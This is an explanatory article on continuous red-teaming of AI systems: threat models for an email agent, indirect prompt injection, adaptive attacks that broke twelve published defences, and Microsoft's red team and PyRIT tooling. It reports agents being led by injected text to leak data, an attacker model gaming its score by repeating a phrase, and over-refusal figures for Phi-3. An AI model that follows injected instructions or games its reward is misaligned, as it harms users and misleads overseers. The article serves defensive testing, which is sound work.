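# Continuous red-teaming of AI systems: how repeated attacks by people and machines find weaknesses and lead to fixes

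## What it means to red-team an AI system, once or continuously

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it on purpose, with its owner's consent, to find weaknesses before a real adversary does. The attackers may be the developer's own staff, outside specialists, members of the public in a contest, or software. In automated red-teaming, software, often another language model, writes, tries and revises the attacks. The target is usually more than a model, because a language model in a product works alongside written instructions, data sources, tools, permissions, filters and logs, and any of these, or the way they fit together, can contain a weakness. Continuous red-teaming repeats the exercise as the system, its defences and the known attacks change, and the developer uses each round's findings in the next version. One-time validation is a single test, usually before release, after which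 the developer assumes the result still holds.

The name comes from military exercises. During the Cold War, American planners had a "red" team play the enemy and try to beat the blue side by whatever means the real enemy might use. Computer security took up the idea in the 1970s, when the US Air Force used "tiger teams" to break into its own shared computers. Firms later began paying specialists to break into their networks and report how they did it. Developers of language models adopted red-teaming in the early 2020s, at first mostly to see whether people could talk a chatbot into offensive or dangerous answers. By 2023 the practice had entered policy. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* lists model evaluations and red-teaming among the processes that many leading companies committed to in July of that year.

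### An assistant for email and calendar

An assistant that reads a user's email and calendar and can send messages is an agent, a language model that takes actions through tools. When the user asks what needs attention this morning, the model picks a tool, such as one that fetches new mail. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model then picks the next step, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the same cycle of planning, choosing a tool, running it and updating the state. The security problem begins with the growing text, because the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as words in one sequence. Markers separate them, but the model has only learned to respect the markers, and it does not always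 do so.

| Part | In the email assistant | Does untrusted text enter here? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the text so far and chooses the next step | Yes, by way of the other parts |
| Developer instructions | Standing text on what the assistant is for and must not do | No, unless an insider changes it |
| Retrieved content | Emails, attachments, calendar entries | Yes: anyone with the user's address can send an email or an invitation |
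| Tools | Functions that search mail, read the calendar and send messages | Yes, in the results they return |
| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions, such as the user's usual working hours | Yes, if the assistant saves something it read in an email |
| Permissions | Limits on what the tools may do, and to which mailbox or recipients | No |
| Filters | Software that checks incoming text or outgoing messages for signs of attack | Yes, as the material they inspect |
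| Confirmation step | A request that the user approve a message before it leaves | Yes, if the draft on the screen repeats an attacker's words |
| Monitoring | Logs and alerts for the developer's staff | Yes, as entries in the log |

Malicious instructions can also arrive in what the user types, and in some attacks the user is the attacker. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat all user input, outside content and tool output as untrusted. They also advise developers to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and to check its output as they would check code from an unknown programmer. This advice is meant for designing against the worst case. To measure how often a given model follows such instructions, testers need to state what they are trying to do.

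### A threat model for the assistant

A threat model states who attacks, what they control and know, what they want, and what counts as success. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish five classes of attacker: an outsider who uses the system like any customer, someone who controls content that the agent will read, someone who tampers with a component before the developer installs it, an insider, and someone who has taken over a service the agent relies on. For an email assistant, the obvious worry is the attacker who controls content, because they only have to email someone who uses the assistant.

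The tester then decides what this stranger controls. In this example, the stranger controls the subject, body and attachments of a single email, but cannot alter the developer's instructions, read the assistant's answers to the user or press the button that approves a message. Allowing ten emails, or an email and a calendar invitation, would make the attacker stronger, so it would be a different test.

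The next assumption is that the stranger knows which product the victim uses and can open an account there to rehearse the attack, which is realistic for anything on public sale. A weaker attacker would have neither advantage, and a stronger one would know how the filter works or have a copy of the model.

The attacker goals in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's survey include leaking data, running up bills, committing fraud and planting a lasting foothold, for instance in the agent's memory. Here the stranger wants a confidential contract. To make success easy to check, the testers put a fake contract containing a unique string of characters in the mailbox. The attack succeeds if the contract's contents reach an address outside the company without the user's approval. If the assistant prepares the message but the confirmation step stops it, the attack has failed by this test, though a team that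 judged the model alone would count it as a success. Two teams could therefore send the same emails to the same assistant and correctly report different results.

### Kinds of attack, and how testers count them

The stranger's email is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions over those of its developer or user. This one is indirect because it arrives in content the agent reads. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from ordinary software. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the assistant. For example, an employee might word a request so that the assistant ignores the developer's rule against emailing people outside the company. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to give help its rules forbid, such as help with a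 fraudulent letter to pensioners.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify jailbreaks as direct injection, and the two do overlap. But the right defense depends largely on whether the user is the attacker or the target. A confirmation step can protect a user from instructions in a stranger's email, but it won't stop a user who wants to send a fraudulent letter.

Testers can write 200 hostile emails in advance and run all of them against every version of the assistant. These static attacks are easy to repeat and useful for comparing versions. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or revises the attack in response to the defence. For example, a tester sees what the filter stops and rewrites the email until it passes. An outside attacker with an account to practise on can adapt too, so a low success rate for static attacks is weak evidence that the assistant is safe against that attacker.

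Developers can also use adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. One common method is reinforcement learning, which scores the results of a model's actions and makes the kinds of action that scored well more likely. It can train a defender by scoring it on whether it completes the user's task despite a hostile email. It can also train an attacker by giving it a score for each successful break-in, or train both against each other (self-play).

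Testers usually measure results by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the attack reaches its goal. The rates per attempt and per scenario can differ widely. Suppose testers set up 20 scenarios, each with its own mailbox, request and document, and make 50 attempts in each. If 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 3%. The rate per scenario is 60% if those successes fall in 12 different scenarios, but 5% if they all fall in one. The rate per scenario also depends on how many attempts the testers allow, because one success is enough for a scenario to count.

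Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, define the rate per attempt and add two cautions. The rate may differ from one session to the next, so they suggest a series of runs to arrive at a rough benchmark. It also depends on whether the attacks suit the product. We would learn little about this assistant from attacks unrelated to email or calendars, however low the rate.

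### One finding, followed round the loop

In an invented example based on the threat model above, a tester sends the mailbox an email that imitates an automatic notice from the company's calendar software. The email implies that a guest at tomorrow's meeting hasn't received the contract yet. The tester then plays the user and asks the assistant to get everything ready for tomorrow. In some attempts, the assistant replies to the notice and attaches the fake contract. It doesn't ask for confirmation first, because the designers had exempted replies to spare users needless clicks.

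The next step is judging which attempts succeeded. A script searches the outgoing mail for the unique string and finds it in 4 of 50 attempts. A person who reads the records finds two more, in which the assistant summarised the contract in the body of the reply and left the string out. The success rate is therefore 12%, compared with 8% from the script alone. Any judge, whether a script, a language model or a person, can miss a real success or flag a harmless reply. For this reason, Srivastava and colleagues treat judging as a classification problem, whose measures include precision and recall.

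In triage the team decides how serious the finding is, how far it extends and who should deal with it. The tester varies the sender, the meeting and the document. The attack still works when the email imitates other kinds of automatic notice, but fails when it looks like a personal letter. So the assistant places too much trust in anything that looks automatic, not just calendar messages, and the exemption for replies turns that mistake into a leak. The team makes the finding a top priority because a stranger can exploit it with one email.

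The developer could fix the model itself by adversarially training it on many variants of the false notice. Every product built on the model would benefit, and no user would have to click anything. But training produces only a tendency to resist, so a disguise unlike those in the training set may still work. Training can also go too far and cause over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests, so that the assistant starts to disregard real notices.

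A filter on incoming mail could block messages that imitate company software without changing the model. But filters have a poor record against attackers who study them. Srivastava and colleagues cite a study in which evasions such as invisible characters got past widely deployed filters in up to 100% of cases. The filter would also miss a false notice in a calendar invitation unless someone connected it to the calendar too.

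A permission could restrict attachments to addresses inside the company. Such limits are attractive because they hold however an attack is worded. But this one would not have stopped the two replies that summarised the contract without attaching it, and it would not stop a leak to a colleague's account that an attacker had taken over. It would also annoy users who have good reason to send contracts to customers.

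The remaining option is to change the product's design by ending the exemption, so that the user sees the recipient and contents of every message before approving it. This would not protect a user who approves messages out of habit, nor would it prevent harms that involve no outgoing message, such as a false item in the morning's summary. Protections outside the model's weights, such as the filter, the permission limit and the confirmation step, are called system-level safeguards. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that no single safeguard is reliable against worst-case input and that developers must therefore combine several. Here the team might end the exemption the same day and train the model for its next version.

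The developer then retests the assistant. Running the original 50 emails again would show only whether those emails still work, so testers who know about the fix write new ones. Some of the new emails use types of disguise that the developer kept out of training, which makes this a held-out test. The testers also give the assistant a batch of ordinary work to see whether it still answers genuine notices.

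The team adds the original emails to a permanent collection for regression testing, which means rerunning past successful attacks on each new version to see whether the weakness has returned. The team has to run each attack many times, because one that succeeds in 12% of attempts would probably fail in a single run even without a fix. The team then revises the threat model. If the developer has since let the assistant open shared documents, the stranger has a new way to attack, and the team repeats the process from there.

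### What a single test leaves out

Suppose instead that the developer had tested the assistant only once, in March, found that 1% of attacks succeeded, and released it. That figure may have been accurate for that version, those tools and those attacks. But in May the developer switches to a newer model, in June it adds the shared documents, and in July somebody publishes a new type of attack. Because nobody has repeated the test since March, the current rate is unknown.

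In their review, Srivastava and colleagues say that red-teaming has to be repeated, especially when the application's structure changes. They include this in their definitions without an experiment to support it, so the case for repetition has to rest on the results of repeated tests. The main argument against repetition is the cost of manual red-teaming, which they describe as slow, expensive and hard to scale. They propose automating it under human direction.

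Repeated testing can also mislead. If a team reruns the same attacks and trains the model on them, those attacks will tend to succeed less often even if the assistant is no harder for an outsider to fool. One test by capable people who adapt to the defences may reveal more than a year of such reruns, so the value of each round depends a good deal on how much of it is new.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, in force since 2 August 2025, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (roughly, the most capable models, whose failures could do harm on a large scale) to conduct and document adversarial testing. According to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments of July 2026 rolled back nothing already in force. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, is a voluntary code that providers may use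 to show compliance. It calls for a full risk assessment before release, with red-teaming as one example of a suitable method. After release, it calls for monitoring, lighter evaluations at set trigger points, and a new full assessment if something such as added tools or a serious incident materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable. The code covers models, not AI systems, though providers are to take foreseeable system architecture into account, so a company that only builds an email assistant on another firm's model would ordinarily fall outside it.

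## Twelve published defences, tested once and then attacked again

Researchers who design a defence for language models usually test it themselves, publish the attack success rate and do no further testing. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve of these defences again. The group came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but most of the new rates were above 90%. The main difference was that the new attacks were adaptive.

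### The defences and their first tests

Three of the twelve change only the text the model reads. Spotlighting adds markers so that the model can tell trusted words from untrusted ones. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, in case the model has stopped following it. RPO, which targets jailbreaks, uses software to find a wording of the developer's instructions that stops known attacks.

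Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign rely on adversarial training with attacks generated in advance: jailbreaks for Circuit Breakers, prompt injections for StruQ and MetaSecAlign.

Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters. The first three are small classifiers trained on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks. Model Armor's design is proprietary.

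Data Sentinel and MELON depend on something the attacker doesn't know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has probably taken control of it, and Data Sentinel flags the text. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the content rather than the user.

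The original tests mostly used attacks written in advance, generic attack software, or both. MetaSecAlign's designers, for example, reported that the fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded 2% of the time. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office work and comes across planted instructions. Data Sentinel's designers did try attacks aimed at their own method, and reported that it missed almost none of them.

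### Attacks fitted to each defence

Nasr and colleagues used four types of attack. Each repeatedly generates candidates, scores the results and uses the promising candidates to generate better ones.

A gradient-based attack uses the model's internal workings to calculate which changes in wording would make the attacker's desired answer more likely. These calculations are unreliable for text because words can't change by small amounts, as pixels can. The group used this method only against RPO, and it succeeded 96% of the time.

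In the reinforcement learning attack, an attacker model trained over many sessions, with five scored attempts in each. It received the part of the original paper that explains how the defence works. The attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, and in every case tested against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it made the target model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

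For the search attack, a language model rewrites the better attempts so far, a second model rates the results from 1 to 10, and software keeps a varied pool of candidates. The group allowed up to 800 queries in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The search succeeded in 96% of them against MetaSecAlign. It also attacked the other defences suited to agents on several models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

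| Defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Success of fixed attack | Success of search attack | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
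| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The success rates are per scenario, and the medians leave out scenarios where the search never succeeded. Some of the gap between the two attacks comes from more attempts rather than adaptiveness, because the fixed attack is a single template while the search had up to 800 tries. Against the filters, the search also received the filter's confidence score, which few outsiders would see. Even so, half of its successes against PIGuard, the most resistant of the seven, took 46 queries or fewer.

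### The human contest

The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. The contest had 40 challenges based on AgentDojo, with ten models and five defences. Participants wrote text for the agent to find in a tool's output, watched what the agent did, and tried again. They didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. Each success earned 5,000 points minus the length of the text, so people had a reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked.

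Nasr and colleagues report that the participants beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contest and the search attack covered, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because it sets one run of the search attack against the best result from many people. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

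The success rates per submission were much lower. With the defence on, they ranged from 0.0% to 2.4% for six models in the MELON challenge. In another challenge, GPT-5's rate was 0.0% with and without Protect AI's detector. People can have beaten every challenge, as claimed, only if fewer than one in 2,000 of those submissions succeeded and the rate was rounded down.

The organisers ran each challenge with and without its defence. In 17 of the 30 pairs in their tables, people succeeded more often per submission when the defence was on. This is probably because the two versions drew people of different skill, or people who had already practised on one version before trying the other. Success rates per submission from an open contest are therefore a poor way to rank defences, though a single success shows that a defence can fail.

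### Why the first tests looked so good

The fixed attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, while the search attack broke 75% of scenarios. A designer who added Spotlighting to this model and ran only the fixed attack would have measured a 0% success rate and might have credited Spotlighting. The search attack still broke 47% of scenarios with Spotlighting on. A static test overstates robustness because its attacks are usually old. Model developers may have trained against them, and designers of defences often use the same or similar examples, so a low success rate may show only that the defence blocks familiar attacks.

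Some of the original papers did use software that optimises attacks, but the attacks were often too weak to show much about the defences. GCG, the best-known gradient-based method, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to write a suffix of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Researchers therefore tend to run such methods on small budgets and without adapting them to the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a new defence, used another group's attack software, but for most combinations of model and defence every attempt scored zero, so the software had no feedback to improve its attacks. These runs could have been reported as a 0% success rate, but the paper says that a failed run like this is not evidence of robustness and limits its claims to static attacks.

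The third problem is that designers were testing their own defences. They know the system best, and Nasr and colleagues urge them to spend time trying to break it. But designers have usually fixed the weaknesses they thought of, and they have little reason to continue once their attacks fail. The same problem appeared in 2020, when Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences against inputs that trick a model into misclassifying them, even though the designers had tried adaptive attacks. More recently, Zhan and colleagues broke eight published defences against indirect injection, succeeding against each more than half the time, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

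People who attack defences also have an incentive to overstate their success, since a paper that breaks twelve defences is more striking than one that breaks five. Automated scoring can exaggerate the results further. In the StruQ tests, the attacker model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, without breaking the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

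### What a run of failures can show

Suppose a tester attacks the email assistant 300 times and never succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is a little under 1%. So the true success rate could still be about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this bound, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

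If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. After 300 attempts it is about 95%. The tester would need 30,000 attempts without a success to bring the upper bound on the success rate per attempt down to 0.01%.

Real attempts are not independent, however, so estimates that assume independence can be too high or too low. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's figures for injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding work. The success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The actual rates were probably lower because some scenarios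 are much harder than others, so attacks succeed early in the easy ones and most later attempts go into the hard ones.

Attackers that learn increase the rate instead. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind study, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used sixteen attacking agents that shared notes and results. With the Gemini 4 Argon model as both attacker and target, the agents broke 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 queries and 34 within 320. At a constant rate we would expect about 26 by then, though with so few scenarios the excess could be partly luck. Learning across scenarios had a clearer effect. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, an Argon attacker with no stored strategies at the start failed to break 35% of scenarios within 150 queries. When the software saved each winning strategy for later scenarios, that share fell to 5%.

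The bound also applies only to attacks produced in the same way as the 300 in the test. If all 300 were blunt demands, it wouldn't apply to an attack disguised as a routine administrative note. Real attackers look for the attack that works best rather than picking at random from a tester's collection, and once they find it they can send it to every user of the product.

### Does a broken defence still slow attackers down?

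Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and say they do not aim to study how hard each defence is to break. One could reply that a defence which fails under unlimited effort may still make attacks too slow or expensive for most people. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

To support this reply, testers would need to have equally skilled attackers work on the same scenarios with and without the defence, and record how success grows with queries, hours and money. The attackers should know how the defence works, because any extra effort it demands may vanish once someone publishes an explanation. The testers would also have to count the ordinary work that the defence prevents, and compare the attacker's effort and spending with the possible gain, bearing in mind that an attacker has to find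 an attack only once even if it works on thousands of users.

The table above shows some of this evidence. Spotlighting only slightly raised the median number of queries needed for a successful attack, from 13 to 14. PIGuard raised it to 46 and held in 29% of scenarios, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%. MELON looks better in the human contest, where it cut the attack success rate per submission from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning. However, that result covers a single pair of tasks, and the search attack needed a median of only 20 queries to beat MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

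The tests by Kurakin and colleagues suit the question better because they vary both the attacker's strength and the number of queries it can make. Attackers built on three weaker Gemini models never broke Argon within 150 queries. Against an attacker built on Argon itself, Argon resisted in 87% of scenarios at 150 queries and 66% at 320, while the older Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 3% and 1%. This is good evidence that the newer model takes more effort to break, but also that its advantage shrinks as attackers get better models.

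These rates are hard to apply to products because the researchers switched off Gemini's safeguards outside the model and used mostly harmless goals, such as logging a health reading during a tutoring task, which a model has less reason to resist than a theft. They also ran a smaller test with the external safeguards on, using a different attacker and AgentDojo scenarios. That attacker broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries, while an attack from a public toolkit succeeded in 2.

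### Retests and new defences in 2026

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested seven of the twelve defences on two small open models and found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks. It compared the most successful attack of each kind on each defence. On one model, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, and on the other the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Even these figures may exaggerate the effect of adapting, because the adaptive rates come from 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable and the static rates from 420. But the attacks may also have been weaker than those of Nasr and colleagues, so the smaller gap is only weak evidence that the defences work.

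He and colleagues argue that most defences fail because they check whether incoming text looks like an attack, and an attacker can always reword it. Their own defence, RETA, trains the model to check whether its next action follows from the user's request. Six adaptive attacks against RETA succeeded on average 2.92% of the time on one model and 3.75% on the other. If each attack ran on 40 cases, that is 7 and 9 successes out of 240 attempts. These are good results, but they come from the designers' own test, as did the early results for the twelve defences.

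One type of safeguard survived a much longer attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its strategies over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a chatbot. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary software checked each answer before the user saw it, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. By the rule above, the upper bound on the leak rate is 0.02%, although the attacks built on one another and so count as fewer than 15,000 independent attempts. Guarding a few known secrets is also easier than deciding whether an email assistant should send a message.

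Nasr and colleagues left out one promising group of defences. In CaMeL, for example, the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted content, so its design would have blocked the attack in most of their scenarios. Nasr and colleagues object that such defences suit only some tasks. Many requests do require an agent to act on what it reads, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email proposes one.

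Narisetty and colleagues tested a related system, Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of permissions. On a small open model, it reduced the average success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to persuade Progent to widen its permissions did no better, at 2.6%. But under attack the agent completed only 27% of its tasks, down from 45%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to the model. The researchers work for a company that builds such tools, and their paper has not been peer reviewed. They tried only one adaptive attack, written by hand, and suspect that its milder wording made the agent less likely to obey it. They plan to test attacks that use only actions the permissions already allow.

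## Microsoft's red team: threat modelling and human-led tests of whole products

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which the company set up in 2018, attacks the company's own products, whereas most of the tests in the previous section took place in simulated offices. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team works and what it has learned. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, the paper draws on 80 operations since 2021. Apps and features made up 45% of the products tested, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants) 15%.

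### Five things to record about an attack

The team describes each attack under five headings. The system is the whole product, and the actor is the person the testers imitate. The technique is what the testers do, matched where possible to the public catalogues of attack methods kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. The weakness is whatever let the attack through, and the impact is the harm that follows. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not assume that the actor is malicious, so the scheme also covers people harmed while using a product as intended.

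| | Video-processing service | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A malicious user | A user in distress |
| Technique | Scanning the service, then uploading a specially made video file | Ordinary conversation over several turns |
| Weakness | A known flaw in an outdated software component | Inadequate safety training of the model |
| System | An application that uses generative AI to process video | A chatbot built on a language model |
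| Impact | Access to internal resources and higher privileges | Possible damage to the user's mental health |

The video service processed uploads with an old version of FFmpeg, a common program for converting video. That version had an ordinary software flaw that allowed server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send requests to machines the outsider can't reach directly. The attack did not depend on how an AI model behaved, so safety training would not have prevented it. The developers installed a secure version of FFmpeg and ran it in an isolated environment without access to network resources. Isolation is probably the more durable fix, because it should also limit the damage from future flaws in FFmpeg.

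In the chatbot case, the testers played users who had depressive thoughts or intended to harm themselves. Software can search the replies for dangerous instructions, but a person has to judge whether a reply would seem cold, dismissive or badly timed to someone in distress. The red team had no settled standard for this and was writing guidelines with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine. Bullwinkel and colleagues give another example in which the user means no harm. A person asks an image generator for a boss and a secretary without mentioning gender, and the testers check the gender of the person it draws in each role.

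Recording the weakness separately from the technique helps a company decide who should fix it. Engineers could fix the video service within its existing code, but the chatbot's developers first had to agree on what a good answer was.

### Why the team attacks systems

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that testers should focus on the whole system because the same model can be vulnerable to different attacks in different products. A weakness in the model may be impossible to exploit in a product that filters the input. Testing the model alone would also miss flaws in the product's databases, filters and cloud services.

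They also argue that real attackers take the easiest route. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues, who found that attackers mostly use much simpler techniques than those in the research literature. In Microsoft's operations, simple handwritten attacks often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Nasr and colleagues also had little need for gradient-based attacks.

Some attacks work only against a whole system because they combine several steps. In one operation, the testers used prompts in a language with little training data to learn which internal functions an application had. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions and extracted private user data. A test of the model's text alone would have recorded some odd answers and a short program but missed the data extraction. Outside testers of OpenAI's ChatGPT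 agent later similarly combined an ordinary software flaw with a hijack of the agent.

The argument is convincing for products with access to tools and private data, though the paper supports it with selected cases rather than a count of weaknesses by type. In the BlueHat India talk *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications* (2024), the team ranked traditional security failures above prompt injection and gave the example of login credentials in a Copilot's source code. Not all testers take this approach, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises the field for concentrating on flaws in models and overlooking the wider system.

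But testing models still matters. The weakness in the chatbot case was in the model's training, and a flaw in a popular model can affect every product built on it. A company that releases a model for anyone to download has little control over the systems others build around it, so it has to build most of the protections into the model itself.

### What people leave to PyRIT

The red team wrote scripts to speed up its work and developed them into PyRIT, an open-source framework for attacking generative AI. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes six components. Datasets hold prompts and templates, and converters change a prompt, for instance by translating it or putting it into an image. Targets connect the software to the model or application under attack. Scorers judge the responses, memory stores everything, and orchestrators combine the other components into an attack.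 An orchestrator may send a list of prompts, or have one model attack another over several turns while a third judges each answer.

The team's tests of Phi-3, a family of small language models that Microsoft released in 2024, show how people and software shared the work. Over six weeks the team prepared hundreds of prompts, some with images, and tested candidate models on 15 categories of harm. It imitated two kinds of user:

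| Imitated user | Single message | Conversation of several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled: asks directly for harmful content | PyRIT sends the prompts in bulk | GPT-4 plays the attacker through PyRIT |
| Intermediate: tries to get round the model's safeguards | PyRIT applies encodings and published jailbreaks to the prompts | People lead the model step by step towards harmful content |

A scoring model labelled the responses, using separate instructions for each category of harm. The testers then checked the labels by hand and corrected any errors (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024, *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*).

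A demonstration of PyRIT shows why this check matters. Lopez Munoz and colleagues used it to extract passwords from Gandalf, a game in which a chatbot guards a secret, and report success on the first four of ten levels. In one published conversation, the chatbot only lists the letters in the password and omits a repeated one, yet the scoring model records a success. In another, the word the chatbot reveals differs by one letter from the password stated in the paper, though this may be a typing error. A person could have checked both answers by entering them in the game.

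Bullwinkel and colleagues say that automation lets the team cover more risks and repeat an attack often enough to estimate how frequently it works, but that people still have to choose which risks to test and decide how serious the results are. They trust language models to recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content, but need specialists to assess answers about medicine, cybersecurity or chemical and biological weapons. They also need people who know the language and culture in which a reply will be read, and people who can say whether a conversation would make a user uncomfortable. Because testers see a great deal of disturbing material, Bullwinkel and colleagues want employers to let testers step away and to provide mental health support.

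### The break-fix cycle for Phi-3

Microsoft used its red team's findings to retrain Phi-3 before release, in what Haider and colleagues call a "break-fix" cycle. The developers began with public safety datasets, which they improved partly by having GPT-4 rewrite the answers. They trained the model on examples of good answers and on pairs of better and worse ones, mixed with ordinary material to keep it useful. They then used automated benchmarks to choose the most promising versions and passed these to the red team, which worked independently of the developers. When the red team found a weakness, the developers built new training data to address it and repeated the process.

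Haider and colleagues say they repeated the cycle "multiple times" but give no number. To measure the improvement, they ran a set of the red team's prompts on the models before and after several rounds. Harmful responses fell by 75% on average across the categories.

This is a large fall, but it doesn't show how much the repetition contributed. Haider and colleagues say that several rounds reduced many more risks than a single round of training typically can. However, they compared models with and without safety training, so the first round could have produced most of the improvement. Measuring harmful output after every round would have shown how much each one contributed. The prompts also came from the red team whose reports had guided the training, and the paper doesn't describe them as a held-out test, so the models may have improved less against unfamiliar attacks.

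Microsoft's automated jailbreak conversations give some reason for caution. In these tests, 11.1% of responses from Phi-3-medium were at least slightly harmful, compared with 15.0% for Phi-2, an earlier Microsoft model. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but the gap is much smaller than 75%.

The Phi-3 models also still refused some harmless prompts. On XSTest, a public set of 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, Phi-3-medium refused 79.0% of the harmful prompts and 12.4% of the harmless ones. Phi-3-small refused 96.5% and 26.4%, respectively. Haider and colleagues describe a trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, but a Llama 3 model from Meta did better than Phi-3-medium on both. It refused 81.5% of the harmful prompts and 2.4% of the harmless ones, about a fifth of Phi-3-medium's rate.

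In August 2024, Microsoft announced Phi-3.5-MoE, a multilingual successor. Fluent speakers attacked it by hand in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The model usually refused direct requests and resisted well-known jailbreaks, but the testers could use role-play over several turns to obtain sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages.

Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that such work never ends. They cite theoretical research suggesting that if a model has any chance of producing a given output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. They therefore aim to make an attack take more effort than it is worth to the attacker. The Phi-3 results count harmful responses rather than an attacker's effort, so they don't directly measure progress towards this goal.

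### Agents and networks of agents

AI agents, which act for their users, gave the red team more to test. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) announced a catalogue of ways in which agents fail, based partly on attacks on Microsoft's own agents. Fourteen months later, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories after a year of tests on deployed agents.

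Human approval was the weakness that testers exploited most consistently. Some testers sent users repeated requests until they wore them down and the users approved without reading. Others exploited agents that were left to decide when to ask for approval, and others split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to need review. In several operations, an outside message led to a serious result, such as stolen data, without anyone clicking anything after starting the agent.

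Microsoft mostly recommends changing the product rather than the model. Ordinary software should decide when an action needs approval, and the approval request should describe the actual tool calls rather than repeat the agent's description of them. The user of the email assistant in the first section would then see the true recipient and attachment, even if an attacker had caused the agent to describe the message as a routine reply. Actions that are hard to undo should need stronger approval.

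The testers also found that many of their most damaging attacks depended on learning how the agent worked, often just by asking it. A threat model should therefore allow for an attacker who starts with no inside knowledge but gains some during the attack. In other attacks, a single injection planted instructions in an agent's memory and the agent acted on them in later sessions, so a test that ends with the first session would miss the harm.

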